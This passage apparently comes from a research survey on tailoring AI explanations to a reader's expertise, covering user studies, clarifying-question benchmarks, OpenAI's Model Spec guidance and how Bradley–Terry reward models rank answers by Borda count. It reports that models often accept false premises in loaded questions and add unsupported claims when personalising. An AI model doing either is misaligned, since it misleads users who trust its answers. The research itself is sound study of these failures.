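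A model that adapts an explanation to an individual user's profile may also make it less accurate. *FaithfulPersona* tests for both adaptation and accuracy, and introduces a method in which a model criticises and revises its own explanations. Those explanations won 61% of comparisons on personalisation, but the judge was another language model, and programmers may judge them differently.

### Tests of current models

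There has been little direct testing of whether the newest models adjust to a stated audience. In *EuroExec* (2026), experts graded the answers of six leading models, including Claude Fable 5 and GPT-5.5, to European business questions. One of the five criteria was whether the answer led to a recommendation and was clear and concise enough for executives. The audience was always executives, so a model that wrote every answer in the style of an executive briefing could score well without adapting to its audience.

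Models released in 2025 can reliably write differently for a child than for a teenager, at least in vocabulary. In the slider study, all five configurations used more jargon in the teenager's version for at least 98% of questions. This is probably an improvement on the GPT-4 of 2023, but the published figures don't show by how much, because Joshi and colleagues pooled their scores across questions, while Panigrahi and August compared versions of the same answer. Rescoring GPT-4's old answers question by question would measure the improvement without new raters.

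It would not show whether people would still rate most answers as high-school level, or whether physicists would still learn so little from the graduate versions. Neither human study appears to have a published repeat with a 2026 model. A repeat should include web answers chosen by people with no stake in the result, and should have raters judge several answers to the same question side by side, so that an easy topic can't make a graduate-level answer look elementary.

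## Whether matching the reader's level helps the reader

A model's ability to write for any audience would matter only if readers benefited. Researchers measure that benefit in four ways, and often treat one as a stand-in for another. For example, the mother whose son still has a fever after three days of antibiotics might rate an answer highly (*satisfaction*), read all of it and ask more (*engagement*), be able to explain afterwards why the fever could persist (*understanding*), or decide correctly whether to call the doctor (*success at a task*). A fluent, reassuring answer could satisfy her without achieving any of the other three.

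### Satisfaction

The largest study, *Speaking the Right Language* (Palta, Chandrasekaran and colleagues, 2025), analysed 25,033 English conversations that people had with Microsoft's Bing Copilot in June 2024. GPT-4-Turbo rated the user's expertise in each conversation on a five-level scale from Novice to Expert, using only the user's messages. It then used only Copilot's replies to rate, on the same scale, how expert Copilot seemed and how expert a reader the replies seemed to be meant for.

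GPT-4-Turbo labelled 64% of the users Novices and rated Copilot Proficient or Expert in 77% of the conversations. The replies seemed to be written for someone with more expertise than the user in 57.4% of conversations, and for someone with less in 4.2%.

Palta and colleagues also had a language model estimate each user's satisfaction from the text, on a scale from −100 to 100. Estimated satisfaction was higher with Proficient or Expert replies at every level of user expertise, and it fell below zero once the user was one level above Copilot. The gap between user and Copilot correlated with estimated satisfaction in complex tasks, such as analysing or creating something (−0.29), but hardly at all in simple ones (−0.04).

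The satisfaction and expertise labels both came from a model, and nobody asked the users whether they were satisfied. Three of the researchers checked the expertise labels on 150 conversations and agreed with the classifier at least 70% of the time, but they used only three levels because five were too hard to tell apart. The results are also correlational, since Palta and colleagues did not vary the replies.

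The labelling prompt also defined "expert" too broadly to isolate technical level. Its definition mentions specialised terms, but also accurate facts, relevant examples and authoritative sources, which a good explanation for a beginner could contain. The finding may therefore show only that people like competent answers, whether or not they are technical. The distribution of labels fits this reading. Copilot was labelled Novice in 17% of conversations and Intermediate in under 2%, which would be odd if the labels measured the difficulty of its answers but natural if failed or evasive replies were put at the bottom of the scale. The label for the intended reader is more relevant to whether matching the reader's level helps. Satisfaction was lower when replies seemed meant for someone less expert than the user, but this explained only 3% of the variation.

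In studies that vary the text and ask readers directly, newcomers to a subject prefer plain language. *Know Your Audience* (August, Lo and colleagues, 2024) reports three experiments with 199, 191 and 203 people, who read summaries of ten scientific papers that had been popular on Reddit. Each summary came in three versions: one for high-school students, one for college-educated adults, and one made of lightly edited sentences from the paper. A science writer wrote the two simpler versions for the first experiment, GPT-3 for the second and GPT-3.5 Turbo for the third.

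The table shows how many points higher readers in the second experiment rated the plainest version than the original text, on a five-point scale. The figures come from the full results of *Know Your Audience*. Only the differences in the first two rows are statistically significant.

| Reader's familiarity with the topic | Ease of reading | Confidence in having understood |
|---|---|---|
| 1 (had never heard of it) | 1.65 | 1.10 |
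| 2 | 0.66 | 0.63 |
| 3 | 0.32 | 0.22 |
| 4 | −0.05 | −0.08 |
| 5 (had written papers on it) | 0.09 | −0.27 |

August and colleagues did not test what readers understood. The plainest versions in this experiment also contained only 42% of the original's facts, so newcomers were more confident about a text with less information. In the third experiment, the model had to explain details instead of dropping them. The plainest versions kept 98% of the facts but averaged 1,005 words, against 483 for the original. Newcomers still preferred them, but by only about 0.4 points on each measure.

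People with scientific training can like plain writing too. In *A Human-in-the-Loop Corpus for LLM-Based Simplification of Scientific Summaries* (2026), readers from science and technology fields preferred a model's simplified summaries for understanding in 73 of 92 judgements, although some thought the originals sounded more scholarly. In the typing study by Park and colleagues, adapting answers to users' own ratings of their expertise also raised satisfaction. Participants did not know which system had written each reply.

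### Engagement

Palta and colleagues measured engagement by the number of words a user typed. By this measure, matching seemed to help. Novices and Beginners typed relatively more when Copilot also came across as a Novice or Beginner, and expert users typed more when it seemed expert. But someone who gets a poor answer may have to rephrase the question several times, and this measure would count the extra typing as engagement.

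August and colleagues split each summary into five sections that readers had to click to open, and recorded which ones they opened. The most knowledgeable readers skipped 0.68 more sections of the plainest version than of the original in the first experiment, and 0.90 more in the second. A quarter of all skipped sections covered the study's limitations. Even an expert who already knows the background cannot know a new study's limitations without reading about them.

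The evidence for this drawback is limited. Only 26 of the 597 readings in the first experiment came from the most knowledgeable readers, and these were spread over three versions. In the third experiment, readers with moderate familiarity skipped more of the middle version than of the plainest or the original version.

Plain language also had no consistent effect on whether people wanted to read further. In the third experiment, newcomers asked for the original paper 11 percentage points more often after the plainest version than after the most complex one. In the first experiment, readers with slight familiarity asked for it 18 points less often.

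### Understanding

Matching explanations to the reader's level has less support from tests of understanding than from readers' ratings. The expertise reversal effect shows that a format that suits novices can be wrong for experts, but the studies behind it used fixed teaching materials. Explanations that adapt during a conversation have had mixed results.

*Generation and evaluation of adaptive explanations based on dynamic partner-modeling* (2026) describes a program that explains the board game Quarto a little at a time. The reader can click a happy or unhappy face, or type a question. The program uses this feedback to update a *partner model*, which records what the reader has understood and assigns probabilities to their levels of expertise, mental load, attentiveness and willingness to take part. It then picks the next step most likely to help. It might introduce a rule by contrasting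 it with chess if the reader knows board games, or simply state the rule if the reader is a beginner.

The researchers gave 199 people one of three explanations: the full version, a version that adapted only to which facts the reader had grasped, or a fixed script that accepted no feedback. On a test of 32 statements about the game, people with the full version scored reliably higher than those with the script. The version that tracked only knowledge scored in between and did not differ reliably from either, so the experiment does not show that the other four estimates helped. It also does not isolate the effect of adaptation, because both adaptive versions averaged about 147 turns, compared with 80 for the script, and readers of the script could not ask questions. Repeating every rule in different words might have helped as much as adapting.

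Fichtel, Spliethöver and colleagues (2025), in *Investigating Co-Constructive Behavior of Large Language Models in Explanation Dialogues*, tested whether an instruction is enough to make a language model adapt to a learner. In one version, they told Llama 3.1 70B, a 2024 model, only to explain a topic. In the other, they also told it to keep checking what the learner understood and adjust accordingly. The 277 participants whose data they kept each talked with one version for up to 15 minutes about Quarto, black holes or the sleep cycle.

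People whose model had the longer instruction sent more messages (9.3 against 8.2) and rated the model as more responsive to them (4.1 against 3.7 out of 5). But their scores did not differ reliably from the others' on comprehension questions (74.6% against 75.1%) or on applying what they had learned (69.5% against 67.0%).

The model may have adapted badly. In 14 conversations, Fichtel and colleagues could compare explanations from before and after a learner signalled confusion. According to a readability formula, the later explanations were about 15% simpler for sleep and black holes but 38% more complex for Quarto. The experiment is therefore better evidence of what the instruction achieved in that model than of what good adaptation could achieve.

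*ReLay* (Chan, Han and colleagues, 2026) reports better results with a newer model. Fifty people without medical training read three expert-written summaries of medical reviews. For three other reviews, they first asked a GPT-5.2 chatbot at least three questions, then read a summary it had tailored to those questions. Their average comprehension score was 9.03 with the expert summaries and 9.83 with the personalised ones. Twenty-seven people scored higher with the personalised summaries and 13 scored lower. The personalised summaries always came second, so practice may have contributed to the higher average. People may also have learned something from the chat before they read the summary.

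Chan and colleagues also found that personalisation can make the added background less reliable. Excerpts from the medical literature supported 64% of the explanatory claims that GPT-5.2 added to its summaries without a reader profile, and 51% of those it added with one. The check used only five excerpts, so some unsupported claims may have been true, but this limitation applies to both figures.

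The largest gain came from adapting the order of an explanation rather than its difficulty. In *Learning from How Users Interpret* (2026), people who read explanations of recommendations answered 86.5% of comprehension questions correctly when the order followed their own history, and between 64% and 73% with three other orderings.

### Success at a task

Readers can understand an answer and still be unable to use it, especially when time is short. In *Is Passive Expertise-Based Personalization Enough?* (Li, Zhang and colleagues, 2025), users of a customer-data platform answered two sets of eight certification questions with an AI assistant's help, with ten minutes for each set. For one set, the assistant adapted its answers to their level, giving novices examples and step-by-step directions and giving experts brief, technical replies. The personalisation was *passive*, meaning users could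 not adjust it.

Li and colleagues analysed results from 13 people. On questions where they consulted the assistant, personalisation raised the average score from 49% to 56% for novices and from 68% to 74% for experts, but lowered it from 56% to 51% for intermediate users. The overall gain of four points is at most about four extra correct answers across the whole group, which could easily be due to chance.

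Under the time limit, participants rated the personalised assistant more helpful (3.08 against 2.84 out of 5) but less easy to understand (3.46 against 3.61). Li and colleagues suggest that its wordier answers may explain the difficulty. Four of the novices later compared pairs of answers to their own questions with no time limit, and found the personalised answer easier to understand in 86% of the comparisons. In the inclusion rule, a deadline raises c, the burden of reading something unnecessary, so the same reader may need less background when time is short.

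People's familiarity with a problem also affects which explanation helps them judge an AI's answer to it. In *Evaluating the False Trust Engendered by LLM Explanations* (2026), people who thought they might solve a problem with more time did worst when the explanation was a summary of the model's reasoning. People who could not solve the problem at all did about as well with the summary as with a list of the answer's merits and faults, although the list made them less likely to accept wrong answers.

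Unlike the work above, *When Models Know More Than They Can Explain* (Shi, Jimenez and colleagues, 2025) separates what people learn from a model from what the model does for them. In the study, 118 people worked out problem-solving strategies with a model and then implemented the solutions alone. Models with higher benchmark scores tended to produce better results, but there were significant outliers, so a developer cannot assume that people will learn more from a more capable model.

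### Liking an answer and learning from it

Readers might like an answer that sounds expert but learn less from it. The Copilot study weakly supports the idea that users like such answers, but Palta and colleagues did not measure what users learned. The newcomers in August and colleagues' experiments preferred plainer text, as did most of the science and technology readers, which counts against a general preference for expert-sounding answers. No experiment described here shows beginners choosing the harder of two answers and then doing worse on a test.

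Readers sometimes prefer the text they understand better. In *Translating Legalese* (2023), people read summaries of court opinions, with either GPT-4 or the legal website Justia as the summaries' author. Those who read GPT-4's summaries were more likely to identify the court's decision and found the summaries clearer.

There is better evidence for a weaker claim, that readers' ratings often don't reflect how much they have learned. In *Beyond Satisfaction*, Shymanski, Brue and Sen (2025) had 189 people practise choosing the best age for someone to start claiming US Social Security. One group got useful explanations, such as that someone with a long lifespan should claim later to get larger monthly payments. Another got empty ones, which only restated that filing at 70 produced the most benefits, and a third got none. In a later test without help, the average error was 2.52 years for the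 group given useful explanations, 3.05 for the group given empty ones and 2.87 for the group given none. Yet people were equally satisfied with the useful and the empty explainer.

Participants' ratings of how well the practice had prepared them did track their test results, with a correlation of −0.39 between rating and error. But they gave these ratings after seeing their errors on the test, so they already knew how they had done, whereas someone who rates a chatbot's answer has usually not yet tried to use it.

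Other studies show the same gap. Chan and colleagues found almost no correlation between people's ratings of the medical summaries and their comprehension scores, although the many perfect scores may have hidden a weak correlation. They also cite a 2025 study by Yue Guo and colleagues in which readers rated model-written and human-written summaries similarly but understood the human-written ones better. In the partner-model study, the three groups reported similar satisfaction and understanding, despite different test scores. In *Do LLM Self-Explanations Help Users Predict Model Behavior?* (2026), explanations raised 28 people's confidence in predicting a model's answers from 3.21 to 4.38 out of 5, but their accuracy rose only from 61% to 63%.

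If raters like a useful explanation and an empty one equally, they will choose each about half the time, and a reward model trained on those choices will not learn to score the useful one higher. Its scores will depend on some other difference, such as tone. In the Copilot study, Palta and colleagues report lower satisfaction when replies were pitched too low, but not when they were pitched too high. If real users react the same way, training on their satisfaction would also push answers towards an expert level, even though most of the users in that study seemed to be novices.

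Using models instead of human raters does not remove the problem. In *Ultra Strong Machine Learning* (2025), explanations that language-model judges rated more highly gave people no advantage over learning alone. Brief explanations by experts did help people who started out stronger. The judging criteria did not penalise explanations for being more complex than the task required.

Developers could instead test what a sample of readers learned from each answer, and check whether the reward model gives higher scores to the answers that taught them more. This takes more work than collecting a click, and the test readers must resemble the intended audience. Shymanski and colleagues cite evidence that experts' ratings are more informative than laypeople's, but an expert rating an answer meant for beginners has to guess what a beginner would learn from it, and the curse of knowledge makes that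 guess unreliable.

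## Asking the reader instead of guessing

A chat assistant can usually ask its reader what they already know, unlike an expert who rates answers meant for beginners. If a stranger writes that a patient still has a fever after three days of antibiotics, asking "Do you have medical training?" may reveal more about what they know than the wording of their message does.

Such a question is a grounding act. Four kinds matter most for explanation:

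- A *clarification* request heads off a possible misunderstanding of something already said. A student learning English said that leading the class was like being a president or mayor, and the teacher asked, "Oh, like a head girl?"
- A *follow-up* question asks for more about something the listener has understood. Someone whose friends were upset about her new job got the reply, "Are you happy about the new position?"
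- An *acknowledgement* signals understanding, as "I see" does.
- A *repair* corrects a misunderstanding, as in "I meant do it in JavaScript, not Python."

One way to tell a clarification from a follow-up is to put "OK" in front of the question. If it then sounds awkward, it is probably a clarification. "OK, do you have medical training?" sounds fine, so it would count as a follow-up even though its purpose is to prevent a misunderstanding. From here on, a *clarifying question* is any question an assistant asks the user before answering, to find out what they want or what they know.

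### How often assistants ask

An early study, *Grounding Gaps in Language Model Generations* (Shaikh, Gligorić and colleagues, 2023), compared GPT-3.5's messages with people's in 300 conversations where one person was teaching English, giving emotional support or asking for a donation. At each of that person's turns, GPT-3.5 generated the next message from the conversation so far. Its messages were on average 77.5% less likely than the human ones to contain a clarification, follow-up or acknowledgement. Teachers asked for clarification in 3.8% of their messages, and GPT-3.5 did so in 0.6%. In one lesson, the teacher asked about the head girl, while GPT-3.5 wrote that leading the class was a big responsibility.

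Two years later, *Navigating Rifts in Human-LLM Grounding* (Shaikh, Mozannar and colleagues, 2025) examined user logs from Bing Chat and from WildChat, a public collection of conversations with OpenAI's models. Assistants asked for clarification in 2% of their turns, while users did so in 6% of theirs. In 45% of their turns, assistants gave more than the user had reasonably asked for, compared with 5% for people playing the assistant.

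People who played assistants also asked for clarification in 2% of their turns, so the chatbots' 2% rate is only weak evidence of a problem. The human assistants, however, handled well-defined tasks such as booking a hotel, which probably need fewer questions. Stronger evidence is that users had to correct or reword their requests in at least 18% of their turns with chatbots, compared with at most 7% with human assistants. On WildChat, the chance that a user's message would be a correction or rewording was 12% at the start of a conversation and 30% immediately after another one, though difficult requests could produce that pattern as easily as early misunderstandings.

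Shaikh and colleagues built a benchmark called Rifts from 1,740 opening messages by real users in the WildChat logs. They trained a model to forecast, from the opening message alone, whether the user would later have to clear something up, build on the reply, or do neither. In the first case the assistant should ask for clarification, in the second it should ask a follow-up question, and in the third it should just answer. Seven models from OpenAI, Anthropic and Meta averaged 23% accuracy, below the 33% expected from random choices. They were right on 96% of the messages that needed no question and on 2% of the others, which is close to what a model that never asked anything would score.

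The forecasts are an unreliable standard, however. The forecaster scored 0.61, where 0.5 is chance and 1 is perfect, although the benchmark keeps only messages it forecast correctly. For one of those messages, "What causes tailbone pain?", the benchmark counts a clarifying question as the right response, but many people would be happy with a list of common causes. When Shaikh and colleagues used a forecaster to tell a small Llama model when to ask, the model's score rose to 54%. Part of that gain came from the test's design, because forecasters of the same kind had selected the messages.

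Nobody appears to have published Rifts scores for models released in 2026, but similar tests suggest that some newer models ask much more often when a task lacks essential information. *Ask Early, Ask Late, Ask Right* (2026) gave three models incomplete workplace tasks and a tool for asking the user questions. GPT-5.2 used it in 52% of sessions, Claude Sonnet 4.5 in 23% and Gemini 3 Flash in none. In *AM-Bench* (2026), a GPT Sol model asked which company's bank transactions to pick out and where to save them. When given complete instructions, it finished the same task without asking anything. The missing information in these tasks was a goal or a format, so the results may not carry over to questions about what a user knows.

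In ordinary question answering, older models rarely asked for clarification even when they could detect ambiguity. Su and Cardie (2026), in *Knowing but Not Showing*, gave ten models, including GPT-4.1 and Claude 3.5 Sonnet, questions such as "Who played Annie?", which has different answers for the films of 1982, 1999 and 2014. Most models correctly flagged 60% to 80% of the ambiguous questions when asked to judge ambiguity, but none asked for clarification on more than about 5% of them when told to answer. The gap resembles the one in Zhang's role-play scenes, where models could state what a character knew but didn't act on it. It may be narrower than the paper's title implies, because the models also flagged many clear questions as ambiguous, and the instruction to answer may have discouraged them from asking.

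A question is useful only if the assistant then uses the reply. Poelitz, Doshi-Velez and Lindley (2026), in *A Benchmark to Assess Common Ground in Human-AI Collaboration*, had 40 people solve puzzles with GPT-4.1 by text chat. One partner could see a target pattern of four tiles and had to guide the other, who had 24 similar tiles to choose from. Pairs without a shared view of the work in progress made more errors than pairs with one, yet used fewer clarifications and repairs. When one person asked "is that right?", GPT-4.1 replied that it couldn't see the board and went on to the next step. Another person told it to rotate a tile by 90 degrees and had to repeat the instruction in the next puzzle. An assistant that forgets in this way could ask about a user's medical training, learn that they are a doctor, and still explain "febrile" to them two messages later.

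### When a question is worth its cost

In the earlier example, 90% of readers know all ten items of background and the rest know none. The loss values are invented, as before. Including everything has an average loss of 9, and guessing each reader's type has an average loss of 3.8 if the guess is wrong 20% of the time. A question that every reader answers correctly removes these losses but adds one for the reader's time and irritation. If that added loss is more than 3.8 per reader, the assistant should guess instead of asking.

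An assistant will be surer about some readers than about others, so it need not ask everyone. Suppose it puts the probability that a particular reader is an expert at p. Including everything then has an expected loss of 10p, and omitting everything has one of 100(1 − p). A perfect question saves whichever of these is smaller:

> value of asking = min(10p, 100(1 − p))

If asking the question carries a penalty of 3, the assistant should ask when p, the probability that the reader is an expert, is between 0.30 and 0.97. An assistant that is 95% sure the reader is an expert should therefore still ask, because a wrong guess would harm a novice so much. One that is 75% sure the reader is a novice should explain without asking.

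Readers can also give the wrong answer. If 10% misjudge their own level, the average loss after asking is 1.9 instead of zero, and the question is worth asking only if asking it adds a loss of less than 1.9. Some students in the typing study by Park and colleagues changed their self-ratings partway through a session. Asking about a particular concept avoids some of this vagueness, but it fails when a reader claims to know the word "translation" because they think it is about languages.

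The reader has to be able to answer the question. *Asking What Matters* (2026) examines GPT-5's questions about incomplete software requests and separates those that could get missing information from the user from those that are unanswerable or redundant. A ten-year-old, for example, can say whether she has learned about cells at school but not how much background in microbiology she needs.

Shaikh and colleagues warned in 2023 that an assistant that constantly checked its understanding would irritate people. Prompting alone is an imprecise way to correct a model that asks too few questions. When Shaikh and colleagues prompted GPT-3.5 to use more grounding acts in the emotional-support conversations, it asked follow-up questions in 42% of its messages, compared with 28% for the human supporters. In *When and How Should an Agent Clarify?*, Li, Wu and Meng (2026) likewise found that prompted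 models either asked about every query or asked vague questions that failed to recover what was missing. Questions about a user's background can also draw out sensitive information that the answer doesn't require.

A layered answer, which gives background on request, avoids the need to ask what the reader knows. In the ten-item example, its average loss is only 0.3 if every novice requests the background, so asking almost any question would increase the loss. But the loss rises by about 0.1 for each 1% of novices who don't request it. If a question adds 1 to each reader's loss, asking is better than layering when more than about 7% of novices wouldn't request the background. Layering therefore suits subjects in which an unfamiliar word stops beginners, while asking is better where they don't notice what they have missed.

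### Why training discourages questions

Training on preference data may explain why assistants so seldom ask. Zhang, Knox and Choi (2024), in *Modeling Future Conversation Turns to Teach LLMs to Ask Clarifying Questions*, point out that raters usually compare only the assistant's next message, without seeing how the conversation would continue. Suppose a user asks "Who played Annie?", and a rater has the 1982 film in mind. One response names the actress from that film, and the other asks which film the user means. The rater prefers the first because it already answers the question, although it would be wrong for anyone thinking of another version.

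Zhang and colleagues proposed *double-turn preferences*, in which the label depends on how the exchange ends. Their procedure for a question such as the one about *Annie* is as follows:

1. Collect the answers that different people consider correct, and treat each as the answer a different user wants.
2. Have the model write six possible clarifying questions and one direct answer.
3. Have a second model write each user's reply to each clarifying question.
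4. Have an answering model produce a final answer based on each reply.
5. Score each clarifying question by the share of users who end up with the answer they wanted, and score the direct answer by the share it would have satisfied.
6. Prefer the response with the higher score. If a question and the direct answer tie, prefer the direct answer.

If three users each have a different film in mind, a direct answer satisfies only one of them. Asking "Which film version?" lets the model satisfy all three, provided it can give the cast of each film. Asking "Do you mean the actress or the character?" would help few of them, so the method also teaches the model which questions are useful. Training then makes the preferred response in each pair more probable.

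Zhang and colleagues tested this on 1,960 short factual questions. They measured F1, which is high only when a system's answers are mostly correct and cover most of the answers users wanted. The table compares models trained to answer directly with models trained to ask a clarifying question every time. For the middle column, a reward model trained on ordinary single-turn preferences ranked the clarifying questions.

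| Base model | Direct answer | Asks, single-turn preferences | Asks, double-turn preferences |
|---|---|---|---|
| Llama 2 7B | 21.1 | 28.3 | 32.8 |
| Llama 3 8B | 24.8 | 30.9 | 36.5 |
| Gemma 7B | 21.1 | 29.5 | 33.9 |

Double-turn preferences raised F1 by about 5 points over single-turn ones. The gain over answering directly is harder to interpret, because F1 for Llama 2 rose from 25.4 to 38.3 even on questions with only one meaning, where there was nothing to clarify. Zhang and colleagues take this as evidence that clarifying questions help even when the original question is clear. But the simulated users, unlike real users, already knew the answer they wanted. The researchers removed only replies that contained it outright, so other replies may have worked as hints.

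Learning when to ask was harder than learning what to ask. When a version of Llama 2 could either ask or answer, its choices matched people's judgements of which questions were ambiguous 53.7% of the time, barely better than the 52.1% that random choices achieved. It did somewhat better at recognising clear questions that it could answer correctly, at 62% compared with 55%. More recently, Li and colleagues used separate rewards for the two skills. One depends on how much the user's reply raises the probability of the correct answer, and the other on whether the query was ambiguous.

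Zhang and colleagues speculate that single-turn labels cause assistants to ask too little. This is unproven, but their results do show that single-turn preferences are poor at picking out useful questions. Other evidence is mixed. The 2023 study by Shaikh and colleagues compared versions of a Mistral model before and after preference training. Follow-up questions fell from 20% of its messages to 16%, but acknowledgements rose from 12% to 19%. All three kinds of grounding act became less likely to appear where people had used them. The Rifts study suggests that models may also learn to answer immediately from the many instructional articles in their earlier training text.

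Double-turn labelling would also need changes before it could teach a model to ask about a user's expertise. The users in these tests differed in what they meant, and a computer could check whether each got the right name or date. A pharmacist and a parent who ask how antibiotics work mean the same thing but need different explanations. To label those exchanges, someone would have to judge whether each person understood the final answer.

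### Readers who believe something false

Asking users what they know will not uncover a belief they have no reason to doubt. Someone who asks "Which antibiotic clears a cold fastest?" presupposes that antibiotics work on colds. If an assistant accepts this and names a drug, it confirms the mistake. The useful grounding act is a repair, such as "Antibiotics don't work on colds, because viruses cause them."

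In *Can LLMs Ground when they (Don't) Know*, Lachenmaier, Sieker and Zarrieß (2025) wrote 882 loaded questions in German about the positions of four German parties to test whether models make such repairs. One question was whether voters had discovered that the centre-right CDU/CSU wanted to replace the euro with a national currency, which the party did not want to do. Each model answered every question three times. Annotators judged whether each response accepted the false premise, rejected it or was too vague to classify.

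| Model | Accepted | Imprecise | Rejected |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-4o | 41.4% | 20.5% | 38.1% |
| Llama 3 8B | 31.3% | 48.1% | 20.7% |
| Mistral 7B | 64.1% | 25.5% | 10.4% |

Lack of knowledge explains only part of this. Lachenmaier and colleagues also asked the models directly about each position six times. Even when GPT-4o answered correctly all six times, it rejected the false premise in all three responses for only 53% of the loaded questions.

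Lachenmaier and colleagues suggest that the models imitate human *face-saving*, the habit of avoiding contradiction to spare people embarrassment. They cite GPT-4o, which answered 89.5% of the direct questions correctly when the right answer was yes, but only 63.6% when it was no. However, a general tendency to answer "yes" would produce the same result without any politeness. The models date from 2024, and some of the party positions may be newer than their training data, so the percentages are a poor guide to today's assistants. The method would work equally well for medicine, with direct questions about whether antibiotics treat colds and loaded questions that assume they do.

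A layered answer doesn't help readers with mistaken beliefs either, because someone who is sure that bacteria cause colds has no reason to open a section on what causes them. The correction has to be in the main answer, even though readers who already know it will lose a few seconds.

### OpenAI's guidance on asking

OpenAI's Model Spec describes how the company wants its models to behave. According to thezvi's *On OpenAI's Model Spec 2.0*, an earlier version included a guideline to state assumptions and "ask clarifying questions when appropriate". In October 2026, OpenAI's *An updated Model Spec for more capable and beneficial AI* announced a version built around five values, with more emphasis on judgement where instructions don't cover a case. In *OpenAI Updates Its Model Spec*, thezvi summarises the new text as saying that a model should cover the possible meanings of an ambiguous request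 where it can and seek clarification as needed.

The new version's examples mostly concern what the model already has in its context. Clubic's *OpenAI veut que ChatGPT comprenne vos intentions* says that a user who wants a marketing plan for a restaurant group should not have to name its three restaurants again after naming them in earlier conversations. But if the model is about to order pad thai and finds a peanut allergy mentioned in an old order confirmation, it should check with the user first. In an example from Infobae's *ChatGPT ahora tiene su propio manual de ética y valores* (2026), a user comparing job offers has previously said that predictable hours matter to them. The model may assume they still do, provided it makes the assumption visible and lets the user correct it.

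OpenAI's advice to developers who use GPT-6.2 Astra leans further towards assuming. Search Engine Journal's *OpenAI Publishes Prompting Guidance For GPT-6.2 Astra* reports that the suggested prompts tell the model to make reasonable, reversible assumptions, state them and keep working. The model should stop to ask only if it is blocked, the task's scope changes greatly or the user has to make a decision, and it should check before doing anything irreversible. Developers can also add a tool that lets the model ask a question while continuing work that doesn't depend on the reply. In emails and documents for outsiders, the model should assume that readers know less of the context than the user does and supply the background they need.

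These examples concern a user's wishes and circumstances, but an assistant could also state its guess about expertise, beginning an answer with "I've assumed you have medical training." Readers can correct a wrong guess if they notice it before acting on the answer. Suppose the guess is wrong for 20% of readers in the ten-item example, and each corrects it at a loss of 3, the earlier figure for a follow-up request. The average loss is then 0.6, plus the time to read one short sentence, so asking beforehand would be better only if the question caused very little loss. Readers should also notice this mistake more easily than a missing definition, since they know whether they have had medical training even when they can't tell what they have failed to understand.

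## What a preference label records when the reader is not recorded

An assistant can find out who its answer is for by asking about the reader's training, but the preference data that developers train it on usually lacks that information. A rater who preferred the antibiotics answer with the transpeptidases may have been a pharmacist whom it suited or a parent who thought it sounded authoritative, and the record would be the same in both cases.

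### How choices become scores

Most reward models rest on the *Bradley–Terry model*, which Ralph Bradley and Milton Terry published in 1952. It gives each answer a score and assumes that the gap between two scores determines how often raters choose one answer over the other:

> P(a preferred to b) = σ(r(x, a) − r(x, b)), where σ(t) = 1 / (1 + e^(−t))

The question is x, a and b are two answers to it, and r(x, a) is the reward model's score for a. The function σ turns the gap between the two answers' scores into a probability. A gap of 0 gives 0.5, a gap of 1 gives 0.73 and a gap of 3 gives 0.95.

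Training adjusts the scores to make this loss as small as possible over n labelled comparisons:

> loss = −(1/n) × Σ log σ(r(xᵢ, aᵢ⁺) − r(xᵢ, aᵢ⁻))

In comparison i, the rater chose answer aᵢ⁺ and rejected aᵢ⁻, and Σ sums over all comparisons. A comparison adds 0.31 to the sum if the chosen answer scores one point higher than the rejected one, and 1.31 if it scores one point lower. Training lowers the sum, so it widens the score gaps that agree with the labels and shrinks or reverses those that don't.

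Neither formula has a term for the rater, so when two raters disagree, the model treats their labels as random draws from the same distribution. Halpern, Micha and colleagues (2026), in *AI Alignment From Social Choice Perspectives*, point out that this treats raters as interchangeable and their conflicts as noise around a single truth.

### Hidden context and the Borda count

*Hidden context* is anything that affects a rater's judgement but that the reward model doesn't receive. Siththaranjan, Laidlaw and Hadfield-Menell (2023), in *Distributional Preference Learning*, introduced the term and worked out what training does when hidden context is present. They write the value of an answer as u(a, z), where z stands for the hidden context, such as the rater's expertise. (The question stays fixed, so x drops out.) Each rater picks whichever answer has the higher value for them. The labels then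 reveal only a share:

> p(a, b) = the share of raters for whom u(a, z) is greater than u(b, z), counting ties as half

The reward model has to give each answer one score, û(a), whoever the rater was. Siththaranjan and colleagues proved that these scores rank the answers by their *Borda count*, a voting rule named after the 18th-century Frenchman Jean-Charles de Borda:

> BC(a) = the average of p(a, b) over all answers b, with p(a, a) = ½

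By the theorem, û(a) is greater than û(b) exactly when BC(a) is greater than BC(b). This assumes unlimited labels, raters who compare every pair of answers equally often, and a reward model that can assign any score to any answer. The loss must also have a minimum, which developers can guarantee by adding a small penalty for large scores.

The proof looks at that minimum, where a tiny change to any one score leaves the loss unchanged. Without the penalty, this requires that for every answer a:

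> Σ σ(û(a) − û(b)) = Σ p(a, b), with both sums over all the other answers b

The left side is the number of wins the model predicts for answer a if it meets each other answer once, and the right side is the number it gets on average from real raters. An answer's predicted wins rise with its score, so the answers with more real wins must have higher scores. The same is true of a chess tournament where everyone plays everyone, and Halpern and colleagues trace the equation to a 1929 paper by Ernst Zermelo on tournament results. Their version of the proof also covers answers that appear in comparisons at unequal rates, in which case the Borda count gives more weight to wins against answers that appear more often.

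Real reward models don't meet all the conditions. Their scores depend on shared parameters, so changing the score of one answer changes others too. Halpern and colleagues describe a proof that this can cause a simple reward model to rank one answer below another even if every rater prefers the first.

### A short, a medium and a long answer

Suppose raters compare three answers to the antibiotics question. S is short and technical, M is medium-length, and L is long and defines its terms. Experts make up 60% of the raters and novices 40%. The values in the table are invented.

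| Answer | Value to experts | Value to novices | Borda count | Average value to raters | Average value if 80% are novices |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| S | 10 | 0 | 0.567 | 6.0 | 2.0 |
| M | 9 | 7 | 0.500 | 8.2 | 7.4 |
| L | 6 | 10 | 0.433 | 7.6 | 9.2 |

S beats each of the others in 60% of comparisons, so its Borda count is (0.5 + 0.6 + 0.6) / 3, or 0.567. The reward model ranks it first although its average value to the raters is the lowest of the three. A label records which answer someone preferred but not by how much, so an expert's slight preference for S over M (10 against 9) counts as much as a novice's strong preference for M over S (7 against 0).

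The result is worse if the assistant's users differ from the raters. If 80% of the users are novices, the reward model gives its highest score to the answer that serves the audience worst. A reward model that was given the reader's type could rank S first for experts and L first for novices, and every reader would get an answer worth 10 to them.

The scores are close together, at about 0.27 for S, 0 for M and −0.27 for L, but the assistant's own training magnifies the gaps. In Halpern and colleagues' idealised case, training multiplies the starting probability of each answer by e^(β × score), where β measures how strongly training favours high-scoring answers. If the three answers start out equally likely and β is 10 (also invented), the assistant gives S 93% of the time and L, the favourite of 40% of the raters, 0.4% of the time.

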